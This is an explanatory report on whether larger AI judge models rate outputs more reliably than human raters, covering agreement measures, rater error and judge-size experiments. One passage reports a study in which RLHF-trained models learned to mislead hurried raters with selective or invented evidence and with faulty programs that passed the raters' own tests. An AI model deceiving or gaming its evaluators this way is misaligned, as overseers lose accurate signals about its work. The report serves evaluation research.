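# Scaling judge models: do larger AI evaluators become more reliable and scalable than human raters?

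## Judge models and how their reliability is measured

A judge model is a language model that assesses the output of other models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to supply the reward signal when they train new models. Human raters (crowd workers, trained annotators or subject experts) did this work first and still do much of it. The case for judges is that they become more reliable as the underlying models grow larger, and can therefore replace human raters, who cannot keep up with the volume of text that models produce. Much of the disagreement among researchers comes from using "reliable" and "larger" in different senses.

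### What a judge receives and returns

A judge model receives a prompt containing the task, the criteria for a good answer, and one or more outputs to assess. It returns a verdict, often with a written explanation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two basic forms of judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and gives it a mark from 1 to 10. Either prompt can also include a reference solution. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Single-answer grading avoids this growth but can miss small differences between two answers.

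Agreement between human and model scores also depends on the grading scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on three scales that differed only in range (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100). The average human score and the average model score agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale.

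A rubric divides a judge's verdict into separately scored items. In *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, the judge awards points for each item, and the tested model's score is the share of available points it earns.

In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judged two answers to an arithmetic problem. A shopper buys five books at $20 each, three at $30 and two at $45, and the task is to find the total. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B answered $295. GPT-4 was given a standard pairwise prompt, with instructions to explain its judgment briefly and then give its verdict as a letter. It calculated the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295 and declared B correct. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 gave when it was shown the problem without the two answers.

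### Judges that reason first, and models that only score

Judge prompts differ in whether they let the model write anything before its verdict. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared several in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. With their plainest prompt, the judge states only its preference. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it first reasons concisely, and with a third, it first writes its own answer to the task and uses that as a reference. Many recent models also produce a long reasoning trace by default, whatever the prompt. A judge that answers at once has no written intermediate steps to work from. One that reasons first can in principle solve the problem before comparing the answers, though the bookshop case is a reminder that it may not.

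A scalar reward model writes nothing at all. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe how developers build one. They start from a language model, remove the final layers that turn its internal state into words, and put in a linear layer with a single output. The training data are pairs in which a rater preferred one answer (the "chosen") to another (the "rejected"). A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model links the two rewards, r₁ and r₂, to the probability that a rater prefers answer 1:

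P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training minimises log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), a penalty that approaches zero as the chosen answer's lead increases and grows when the model scores the rejected answer higher. The reward has no natural unit and comes without an explanation.

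Judge models and reward models have become less distinct, because a judge's written preferences can also serve as a training reward. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes judges as a form of generative reward model.

### Where the claim comes from

Developers usually train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a scalar reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chat model (the "policy") to earn high rewards. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, puts the human input at tens of thousands of preference labels or more. Collecting these labels is the bottleneck, and each change of objective requires new ones.

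Bai and colleagues replaced some human preference labels with a model's verdicts. They had one model write two responses to each of a large set of harmful prompts, then asked a second model, in a multiple-choice question, which response better satisfied a given principle. There were about ten principles, written in plain language. The researchers trained a preference model on the answers and used its scores as the reward, so the judge's verdicts influenced the policy only indirectly. The AI labels covered only harmlessness; people still provided the labels for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues later extended AI labels to summarization and helpfulness, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) recounts.

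In the same Anthropic paper, researchers wrote and ranked 438 pairs of responses, then asked language models of increasing size to pick the better response in each pair. They counted a choice as correct if it matched their own ranking, and extrapolated from the trend that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with preference models trained on human labels. They said AI supervision could work for very capable systems if the supervisor's capability rises in proportion to that of the model it supervises and the supervisor stays aligned with its developers' goals.

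Zheng and colleagues gave the method its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge". They called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. They concluded that a judge model is a scalable way to approximate human preferences, which is a narrower claim than saying its verdicts are right.

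*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the preferences in AI labels come from the developer's written principles and whatever the labelling model learned in training, and no longer from a sample of people.

### Repeatable, in agreement with people, correct

A judge is repeatable, or has high test-retest reliability, if it gives the same verdict when asked again about the same item. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured this in *Reliability without Validity* by running each item three to five times, with the randomness setting ("temperature") at zero and stored responses disabled so that every run produced a fresh verdict. Repeatability is the cheapest kind of reliability to test because it needs no human labels. For the same reason, it cannot establish validity, which is whether the verdict measures what it is meant to measure.

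The second sense is agreement with human raters. The judge's verdict is compared with a human label, which is the verdict of one or more people. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the two match. Human preference is a natural standard when the aim is to predict what people will like, and agreement among judges cannot substitute for it. Li and colleagues found that the average score of their six models was highly reliable as a panel score on every scale, but its agreement with the human average was consistently lower.

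Correctness, the third sense, needs an independent standard, such as a checked answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests that a program must pass. Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers under time pressure judge answers to hard questions poorly, because they may favour the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. They propose judging first whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and last its style. If the question asks for the capital of Spain, a judge should therefore prefer "Barcelona" to "1+1=2", because the wrong city at least attempts to answer the question.

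*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common summary that human feedback is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse. The distinction is useful because noise averages out over many verdicts and bias does not, so more verdicts from one biased judge only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. But the "low-bias" description of human feedback is hard to reconcile with what Tan and colleagues say about crowd workers and long answers, and how far it holds depends on the task.

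### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two raters who choose at random will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own overall proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. If a judge model and a human each prefer the first answer half the time and the second answer the other half, they would agree on 50% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, then κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which means their agreement is 70% of the way from chance to perfect.

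If both raters choose the first answer 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 85% agreement gives a κ of only about 0.17.

A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts give no information about which answer is better. If the better answer comes first in half the pairs, the judge agrees with the labels 50% of the time, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0. Real judges are less extreme, but Norman and colleagues found two in production use that combined very high repeatability with a marked preference for one position.

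Kappa can't measure a judge's reliability when the correct answer is always listed first. If a judge picks the first answer in a share q of cases, its observed agreement and chance agreement both equal q, so κ is 0 however good the judge is, or undefined (0/0) if it always picks the first answer. Norman and colleagues describe this problem in one way of loading the RewardBench test set, and avoided it by randomizing the order of the answers.

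Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. In Zheng and colleagues' data on first-turn questions, GPT-4 and human raters agree in 85% of cases if ties are left out and in 66% if ties and inconsistent verdicts are included. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% raw agreement on the same benchmark has a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, but 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 with two balanced verdicts and about 0.78 with three (first, second, tie), since chance agreement would fall to a third. A likelier explanation is that their raw figure leaves out ties while their kappa appears to include them. Their advice to report kappa is still sound.

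For numerical marks, researchers often report a correlation. *PLawBench*, for example, uses one to choose its judge by comparing models' marks with those of three legal experts. A correlation ignores constant differences, so a judge that gives every answer two points more than the experts do correlates with them perfectly despite never giving the same mark. Li and colleagues therefore use the intraclass correlation, which falls when two raters rank answers differently and also when one gives consistently higher marks than the other.

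### What "larger" refers to

Strictly, a larger model is one with more parameters, the numbers set during training. Bai and colleagues could compare models by parameter count because they had a series of their own, all pretrained by the same method. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a similar comparison if they come from the same family.

Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's service, do not publish parameter counts. Most comparisons of "size" at the frontier therefore compare a later model with an earlier one, or a more expensive tier with a cheaper one. A later release may well have more parameters, but it also has different training data and methods, and any of these could improve its judging. Norman and colleagues list their 21 judges by release date, tier and price, which are only loosely related. GPT-oss 120B, with roughly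 120 billion parameters, cost $0.15 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while Qwen 3 8B, with about 8 billion, cost $0.20. GPT-5.4-mini came out eleven months after GPT-4.1 and cost well under half as much.

"Larger" can also mean more computation per verdict. The same model can reason at greater length, or researchers can combine several of its verdicts by vote or average (a jury). Bai and colleagues, for example, sampled five chains of reasoning and averaged the resulting probabilities. Differences in reasoning also make model releases harder to compare, because recent models often reason by default. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited that reasoning where they could. This made the judges more comparable, but the results do not describe the newest models as people ordinarily run them.

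### The main test sets

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, both from Zheng and colleagues, use human preference as the standard. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Its 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote before learning which is which. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

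LLMBar, from Zeng and colleagues, contains 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other departs from it. In 319 of them, the adversarial set, the worse answer tends to look better, for instance because its tone is more polished. The researchers kept a candidate pair for this set only if judges built on ChatGPT mostly failed to pick the better answer, and then checked the pair by hand. ChatGPT's poor results on this set therefore partly reflect how the pairs were selected.

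JudgeBench tests whether judges can identify the objectively correct answer. Tan and colleagues took hard questions with checkable answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. That gave 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer by the same model, so a judge cannot rely on differences in style between models. The researchers acknowledge that using GPT-4o's answers may make the set harder for GPT-4o than for other judges. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero and one that guesses at random scores about 25%. *JudgeProfile* (2026) still uses the set and reports results for recent models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

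RewardBench consists of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, across chat, safety and reasoning. Lambert and colleagues designed it for scalar reward models, which score the two answers separately. A model is correct on a pair if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random scoring yields 50% accuracy. Researchers now also use it to test judge models. Some of its chat pairs come from MT-Bench and LLMBar, so good results on all three are not fully independent evidence that a judge is reliable.

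## Studies of human raters

Most test sets for judge models use human verdicts as the target, so a judge's score depends partly on how good those verdicts are. Researchers check the verdicts by comparing them with other raters' verdicts or with a verified answer. High agreement between raters does not guarantee a low error rate, because raters can make the same mistake.

### How often raters agree

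Zheng and colleagues' raters agreed with each other roughly 80% of the time on MT-Bench, excluding ties, but that figure comes from a minority of the data. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that only 761 of the benchmark's roughly 2,400 conversation pairs had verdicts from two or more people, so human agreement on the rest is unknown.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, calculated what they call a human ceiling for two other test sets by holding out one annotator at a time and comparing that person with the others. On PandaLM, which has pairs of answers to general instructions, κ was 0.920. On 200 answers to technical questions, each graded on a three-level scale, it was 0.562. Part of the difference comes from selection, because the researchers dropped the PandaLM items that most annotators had called a tie. This left 894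 pairs and removed many of the close calls on which people are most likely to disagree. The technical set was not filtered this way, and its raters had to grade single answers rather than compare pairs.

Expertise doesn't ensure agreement either. In SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries, five crowd workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a κ of 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts, using a version of κ that gives more weight to larger disagreements. The experts' κ rose to 0.71 after they did a second round of scoring. This may mean that they came to interpret the criteria in the same way, which would make their scores more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

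The lowest agreement figures come from school science. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models assess twelve teaching units, drawn from well-regarded programmes, on nine criteria. Each of the 324 resulting evaluations contained a score from 0 to 3, a rationale and a suggestion, and two science education experts marked whether they agreed with each part. Agreement between the experts (κ) was about 0.29 in physical science, 0.47 in life science and 0.49 in earth science. With roughly a hundred evaluations per field, the differences between fields could be due to chance. The experts also responded to the models' scores instead of scoring the units themselves, so the figures measure agreement about the models' work. Agreement might be higher or lower if the experts scored the units without seeing the models' scores.

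There is almost no evidence on whether human raters are consistent with themselves. A person's standard can shift over a long batch (rater drift), and the simplest way to detect this is to give the same person the same item twice. Essay graders and clinicians routinely report such checks. Haldar and Hockenmaier found none in the human annotations of existing benchmarks, and they cite a survey of 135 papers, only 18% of which reported any agreement analysis. Researchers can measure a judge model's repeatability by rerunning it, but they have no figure for human raters to compare it with.

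### Errors that raters share

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that human raters' mistakes follow a pattern, so adding raters would not cancel them out. One group of paid crowd workers on Prolific scored the overall quality of model outputs by whatever criteria they thought important, while a different group marked specific errors in the same outputs. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it much less, so a single preference score can hide them.

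The researchers also planted some answers written for a different prompt. Raters scored these lower than the genuine answer beside them over 97% of the time, so nearly all the raters were paying attention. But they also marked the planted answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression and let it influence their marks on individual errors. If so, splitting a verdict into separate rubric items does not produce independent measurements.

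In a further experiment, a hidden instruction told the models to answer cautiously or assertively, and crowd workers again marked the errors. The researchers checked about 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, they obtained these rates of factual error:

| Tone of the answers | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
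| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three tones in the opposite order to the researchers. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about sixty outputs per tone, so the differences among their three figures are uncertain, and they knew what they were looking for. But the gap between the two groups' figures for assertive text is too large to be explained by sample size. Complex language had no comparable effect on the crowd workers, whose factual marks hardly changed between simple and technical wording.

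Overall quality scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues caution that causation could go in either direction, because better answers may sound more confident.

### Rater error after training for approval

Human error rates also depend on how developers trained the model being assessed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people assess two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Both tasks have an independent standard of correctness. For the questions, it is the answer that three to five people settled on without a time limit. For the programs, it is a set of about 34 tests for each program.

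Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The training rewards were proxies for human approval and did not come from these raters. For the questions, the researchers trained one reward model on earlier human verdicts about similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests of their own.

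Training barely changed how often the models were correct, while human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The raters' error rate rose in all three cases:

- from 42.9% to 58.5% on questions, with the reward model built on earlier verdicts
- from 40.8% to 48.2% on questions, with the one built on Chatbot Arena votes
- from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs

In the first case, the raters' error rate was above the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way question. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests and were harder to read.

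The time limit explains part of the result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people can read in three minutes, and the raters were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model's training. People with more time can do the task, since an untimed group supplied the correct answers. Time pressure alone cannot explain the increase in errors, however, because the limits were the same before and after training. The experiment is good evidence that hurried raters become less accurate when a model has learned to win approval. It is weaker evidence about experts who have hours to spend on one answer, or about much larger models.

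### When the rater uses a model

Some labels attributed to human raters may come from language models. Researchers asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise text. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimates that the workers used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries, based on keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a follow-up on Prolific a few weeks later, puts the share at about a third among 168 workers. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries from people who had copied text and 9% of the others, which suggests it was detecting actual use of language models.

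Both studies concern writing, so their figures do not transfer directly to rating. A rater who only clicks on the better answer has less work to hand over to a model, but also leaves no text for a classifier to examine. If raters consult a model, a judge's agreement with their labels is partly agreement between models and overstates how well the judge predicts people's own judgments.

### More than one defensible verdict

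Raters sometimes disagree without either making a mistake. In one example from He and colleagues, two experts scored a lesson in which eight- and nine-year-olds build sculptures that balance. One gave it the top score of 3 because the pupils predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts the pupils to use ideas such as force, and the lesson could pass for arts and crafts. The experts had different views of what good science teaching requires, and the rubric did not specify which view to apply.

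*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for items that a single rater could reasonably judge in more than one way. It arises when an item lacks context or when the criterion is vague, as "toxic" is. Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which the rater must pick one option. The alternative is to let raters select every option they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the selected options a response set.

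Suppose raters must say whether a comment is toxic. Forty per cent think only "yes" is reasonable, 30% think only "no" is, and 30% would accept either. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, "yes" wins by 55% to 45%. Suppose also that a judge model, over repeated runs, rates the same answers reasonable in the same proportions, but always chooses "no" when it rates both reasonable. It then answers "yes" 40% of the time and "no" 60% of the time. The majority answer is "yes" for the raters and "no" for the judge, so the judge fails this item even though its ratings of which answers are reasonable match the raters'.

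Collecting more forced-choice ratings does not solve the problem, because a 55–45 split could equally come from raters who all had firm opinions. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal raters' response sets only if the task tells raters what to do when several options seem right. One remedy is to add a "maybe" option with instructions for when to use it. Otherwise, they recommend collecting response sets and letting whoever uses the judge decide how to treat unclear cases. For example, a content moderator might want to remove anything that is toxic on some reasonable reading.

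Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating judges against forced-choice labels instead of response sets could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse. In their toxicity example, the human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often raters who had not labeled a comment toxic would also have accepted that label. In an earlier draft with five judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the most human-like filtering decisions if that share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did if it was 30% or more. Without response sets from actual raters, it is impossible to tell which of the two was better.

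### The ceiling set by the labels

Where a correct answer exists, errors in the human labels limit what a good judge can score. If each two-way choice in a set has one label, from a rater who is right 80% of the time, a perfect judge will agree with the rater only when the rater is right, so it will score 80%.

For a judge with accuracy a and a rater with accuracy q, whose errors are independent of each other:

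agreement = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

The first term covers items that both get right, and the second covers items that both get wrong, where they still agree because a two-way choice has only one wrong answer. Noisy labels make good judges look more alike than they are. With q = 0.8, a perfect judge scores 80% and a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%, so a true difference of ten points shrinks to six.

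If each item has two possible answers and raters make errors independently, two human raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on only 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of items. A judge with 90% accuracy would agree with either of them on 74%. This is one way a judge can match people more often than people match each other, as GPT-4 roughly did on MT-Bench, and under these assumptions it would be a sign of real accuracy.

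The assumption that judges and raters make independent errors may not hold. A judge that copied all the rater's verdicts would score 100% agreement while being right 80% of the time, and would rank above a perfect judge. Real judges can also gain some agreement by sharing raters' errors. If crowd workers overlook factual errors in assertive text, a judge with the same weakness will agree with them on items they labelled wrongly. A score above the human figure may therefore reflect better judgment or a shared bias. Telling these apart requires an independent standard, which later comparisons of judges with human raters use.

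### One rater or a panel

Researchers often combine several people's verdicts into one label, which raises the bar for a judge. For numerical scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected gain:

reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, measured as the correlation between two raters' scores for the same items. With r = 0.4, a panel of five raters has a reliability of (5 × 0.4) / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 2 / 2.6, or about 0.77. Each additional rater adds less, and reaching 0.9 would take fourteen raters.

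A judge model can therefore be better than a single human rater but worse than a panel. Under the formula's assumptions, a score's correlation with the average of a very large panel is the square root of the score's reliability. In this example, that is about 0.63 for one rater and 0.88 for the average of five. A judge whose scores correlate with the large panel's average at 0.75 would predict that average better than any one of the raters, but worse than the average of five.

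On Yang and colleagues' technical questions, where annotators often disagree, the best judge reached a κ of 0.620, compared with 0.562 for humans. On PandaLM, where people agreed far more, the best judge reached 0.753, compared with 0.920 for humans. The first result puts the judge slightly ahead of a typical single annotator, but it does not show that the judge is better than the annotators' combined verdict.

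Even a small panel of raters makes a considerable difference. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Using three ratings per item instead of one helped more in selecting a good judge than changing the agreement measure did.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors, so combining a panel's ratings removes only the errors its members do not share. When Hosking and colleagues combined several crowd workers' marks for each output, the preference for assertive answers remained. They suggest trained and incentivised annotators as a partial remedy, though these cost more, and Wen and colleagues' raters were also screened, trained and paid for accuracy.

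## Experiments that vary the size of the judge

The first evidence that larger judges are more reliable came from comparisons with human choices. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, larger models matched the researchers' own rankings more often than smaller ones did. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues reported the same trend for human preferences between summaries. Later experiments cover many more judges, and some score them against checked answers. Size matters a great deal on some test sets and hardly at all on others.

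### A trivia test with eleven models

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), which shares its title with a later paper by He and colleagues, used a task on which people hardly disagree. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions. Each judge compared the answers with a list of accepted ones and replied with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers used Scott's π to measure agreement. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it estimates chance from the two raters' pooled verdicts.

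Human raters agreed with their own majority verdict at a π of about 0.96. Only GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B came near that, with values in the high 0.80s. Llama 3 8B scored 0.59, although its raw agreement with people was above 80%.

Thakur and colleagues tested eleven models and two string-matching rules as judges, and conclude that only the best and largest align reasonably with humans. Llama 2 70B did not make the top three, although it is as large as the two Llama models that did. A high parameter count was therefore not enough to make a good judge, even on trivia with the answers supplied.

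Judges could rank the nine models well without being nearly as good at marking individual answers. Mistral 7B had a π of only 0.66, and a rule that checks whether an accepted answer appears anywhere in the text had 0.64. Yet both ranked the models almost as people did, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, because their errors were consistent enough across models to leave the order nearly unchanged.

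### Twenty-one judges on three test sets

Norman and colleagues ran a far larger comparison in March and April 2026, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 verdicts. Every judge used the same pairwise prompt on MT-Bench (2,391 pairs, human preference), JudgeBench (350 pairs, objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs, chosen versus rejected answers). The table lists seven of the judges, starting with the three successive OpenAI flagships.

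| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, κ | JudgeBench, κ | RewardBench, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.830 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
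| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |

Across all 21 judges, raw agreement on MT-Bench ranges only from 0.788 to 0.851, while κ on JudgeBench ranges from 0.271 to 0.875. A developer who looked only at MT-Bench would see no reason to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, but on JudgeBench that change raised raw agreement with the correct answers from 67% to 81%. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

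Noise in the human labels explains part of the contrast. Raters agree on roughly 80% of MT-Bench pairs. If their errors are independent, each rater is right about 89% of the time, and scoring against one rater's labels shrinks a true difference between two judges by a little under a quarter. This effect is far too small to reduce a range like JudgeBench's, where raw agreement runs from 0.645 to 0.964, to the six points seen on MT-Bench.

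The pairs probably matter more. MT-Bench compares answers from six different models, and where one model is much weaker than the other, even a small judge can tell which answer is better. In JudgeBench, both answers come from the same model, so the judge has to find the mistake. Results from *JudgeProfile* are consistent with this. When two of its judges preferred different answers, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate.

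*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgment errors from biases. A judgment error is a failure to spot a mistake, caused by limited knowledge or reasoning, while a bias is a systematic preference for something irrelevant to the task. A more capable model should make fewer judgment errors, but its biases won't necessarily shrink at the same rate.

Norman and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of sizes within a release, because developers sell a cheaper and presumably smaller version beside the main model. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini (κ 0.325) did as well as GPT-4o (0.309), and GPT-4.1-mini (0.466) did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 (0.487). With 350 pairs, a mid-ranking judge's κ has a standard error of about 0.05, so both gaps could easily be chance. The gap was much larger in the next release, where GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.372, below both GPT-5.4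 (0.606) and the previous mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.782) also scored below Claude Opus 4.6 (0.875). The benefit of the larger version seems to depend on how the developer made the smaller one.

The judges did not all run under the same conditions. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning for GPT-5.4 and several others, and capped it at 128 tokens for Google's two Pro models. Their settings list no such limit for GPT-oss 120B and MiniMax M2.7, which both reason by default. On JudgeBench, GPT-oss ranked sixth and MiniMax fifth, ahead of GPT-5.4 in ninth, but on MT-Bench they ranked only twelfth and seventeenth. Their lead over GPT-5.4 on hard questions may come from their built-in reasoning.

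### Ties and "kappa deflation"

Norman and colleagues' headline finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds κ by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They call the gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. The formula for κ gives the size of the gap that chance alone can produce:

gap = (1 − agreement) × c / (1 − c)

where c is chance agreement. Norman and colleagues put c at about one third for MT-Bench, so chance can explain a gap of only 7.5 points for a judge with 85% agreement. They report a gap of about 37.

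The rest of the gap is consistent with κ including ties and raw agreement excluding them. If chance agreement c is one third, a κ of 0.48 corresponds to agreement of only about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues report for GPT-4 with ties and inconsistent verdicts included.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a raw agreement of 0.848 and a κ of 0.489, which implies agreement of about 0.659 with ties included. Including ties therefore lowers the score by 19 points, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 17. Reversing the order attributes 8 points to chance and 28 to ties, because the chance correction takes more from a lower score. Depending on the order, ties account for between half and four fifths of the gap between raw agreement and κ.

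Norman and colleagues also say that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but two raters with similar habits agree by chance least often when they use every option equally. At the same raw agreement, chance correction should lower a balanced two-way score twice as much as a balanced three-way one. Yet they report an average gap between raw and corrected scores of 38.6 points on three-way MT-Bench and about 10 on two-way RewardBench. Higher agreement on RewardBench explains some of that difference, but chance cannot explain the large gap on MT-Bench.

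JudgeBench, which has no tied labels, shows a smaller discrepancy of the same sort. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.964 should give a κ of about 0.93, but the reported value is 0.841. Perhaps the judge declared some ties, which were excluded from one figure and counted as errors in the other. The top judge depends on the measure, since Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on raw agreement and Claude Opus 4.6 on κ.

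Ties help explain the low κ on MT-Bench. When people prefer one answer, the judges pick the same one about five times out of six, well above chance, but they agree with people much less about when two answers are equally good. Users can tolerate that weakness if they only want to know which of two chatbots people prefer, but not if they want to know whether a new version is any better than the old one.

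### Parameter sweeps within one family

Judge models from different developers differ in training data and methods as well as size. Yang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by testing four models from one generation of Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The standard against which the judges are scored differs among the four test sets.

| Test set | What the labels record | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
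|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (419 pairs) | Which answer follows the instruction | 0.463 | 0.678 |
| Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs) | Users' votes | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| PandaLM (894 pairs) | Annotators' preferences | 0.779 | 0.769 |
| Judge's Verdict (200 answers) | Annotators' three-level grades | 0.595 | 0.530 |

The largest gain is on LLMBar, where most pairs contain a worse answer that looks better. The smallest judge scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, though its margin of error includes 50%. Increasing the number of parameters nineteenfold made no difference on PandaLM. The apparent decline on Judge's Verdict is based on 200 answers, and the margins of error for the two sizes overlap.

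Yang and colleagues then used McNemar's test to compare each Qwen3 model with the next size up, and each release from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, with the next release. They ran nine tests on each family. McNemar's test ignores the items that both judges got right or both got wrong, and checks whether one judge did better on the rest by more than luck would explain. With eighteen tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would come out positive by luck even if no judge were better than the one it was compared with. Holm's correction guards against this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.003, the next smallest to be below 0.05/17, and so on.

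Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters remained statistically significant after the correction, and only on LLMBar (0.463 to 0.617) and Chatbot Arena. The lack of significant gains beyond 4B is weak evidence of a plateau, because LLMBar accuracy rose another six points between the 4B and 32B models, and its 419 pairs are too few to confirm gains of a few points per step. Yang and colleagues did not test the 4B model directly against the 32B.

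Newer releases did no better than larger models. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points between consecutive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, and none of these differences was significant, even before correction. By contrast, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 0.900 on LLMBar, 22 points above Qwen3 32B. That gap is about as large as the gain across the whole Qwen3 sweep.

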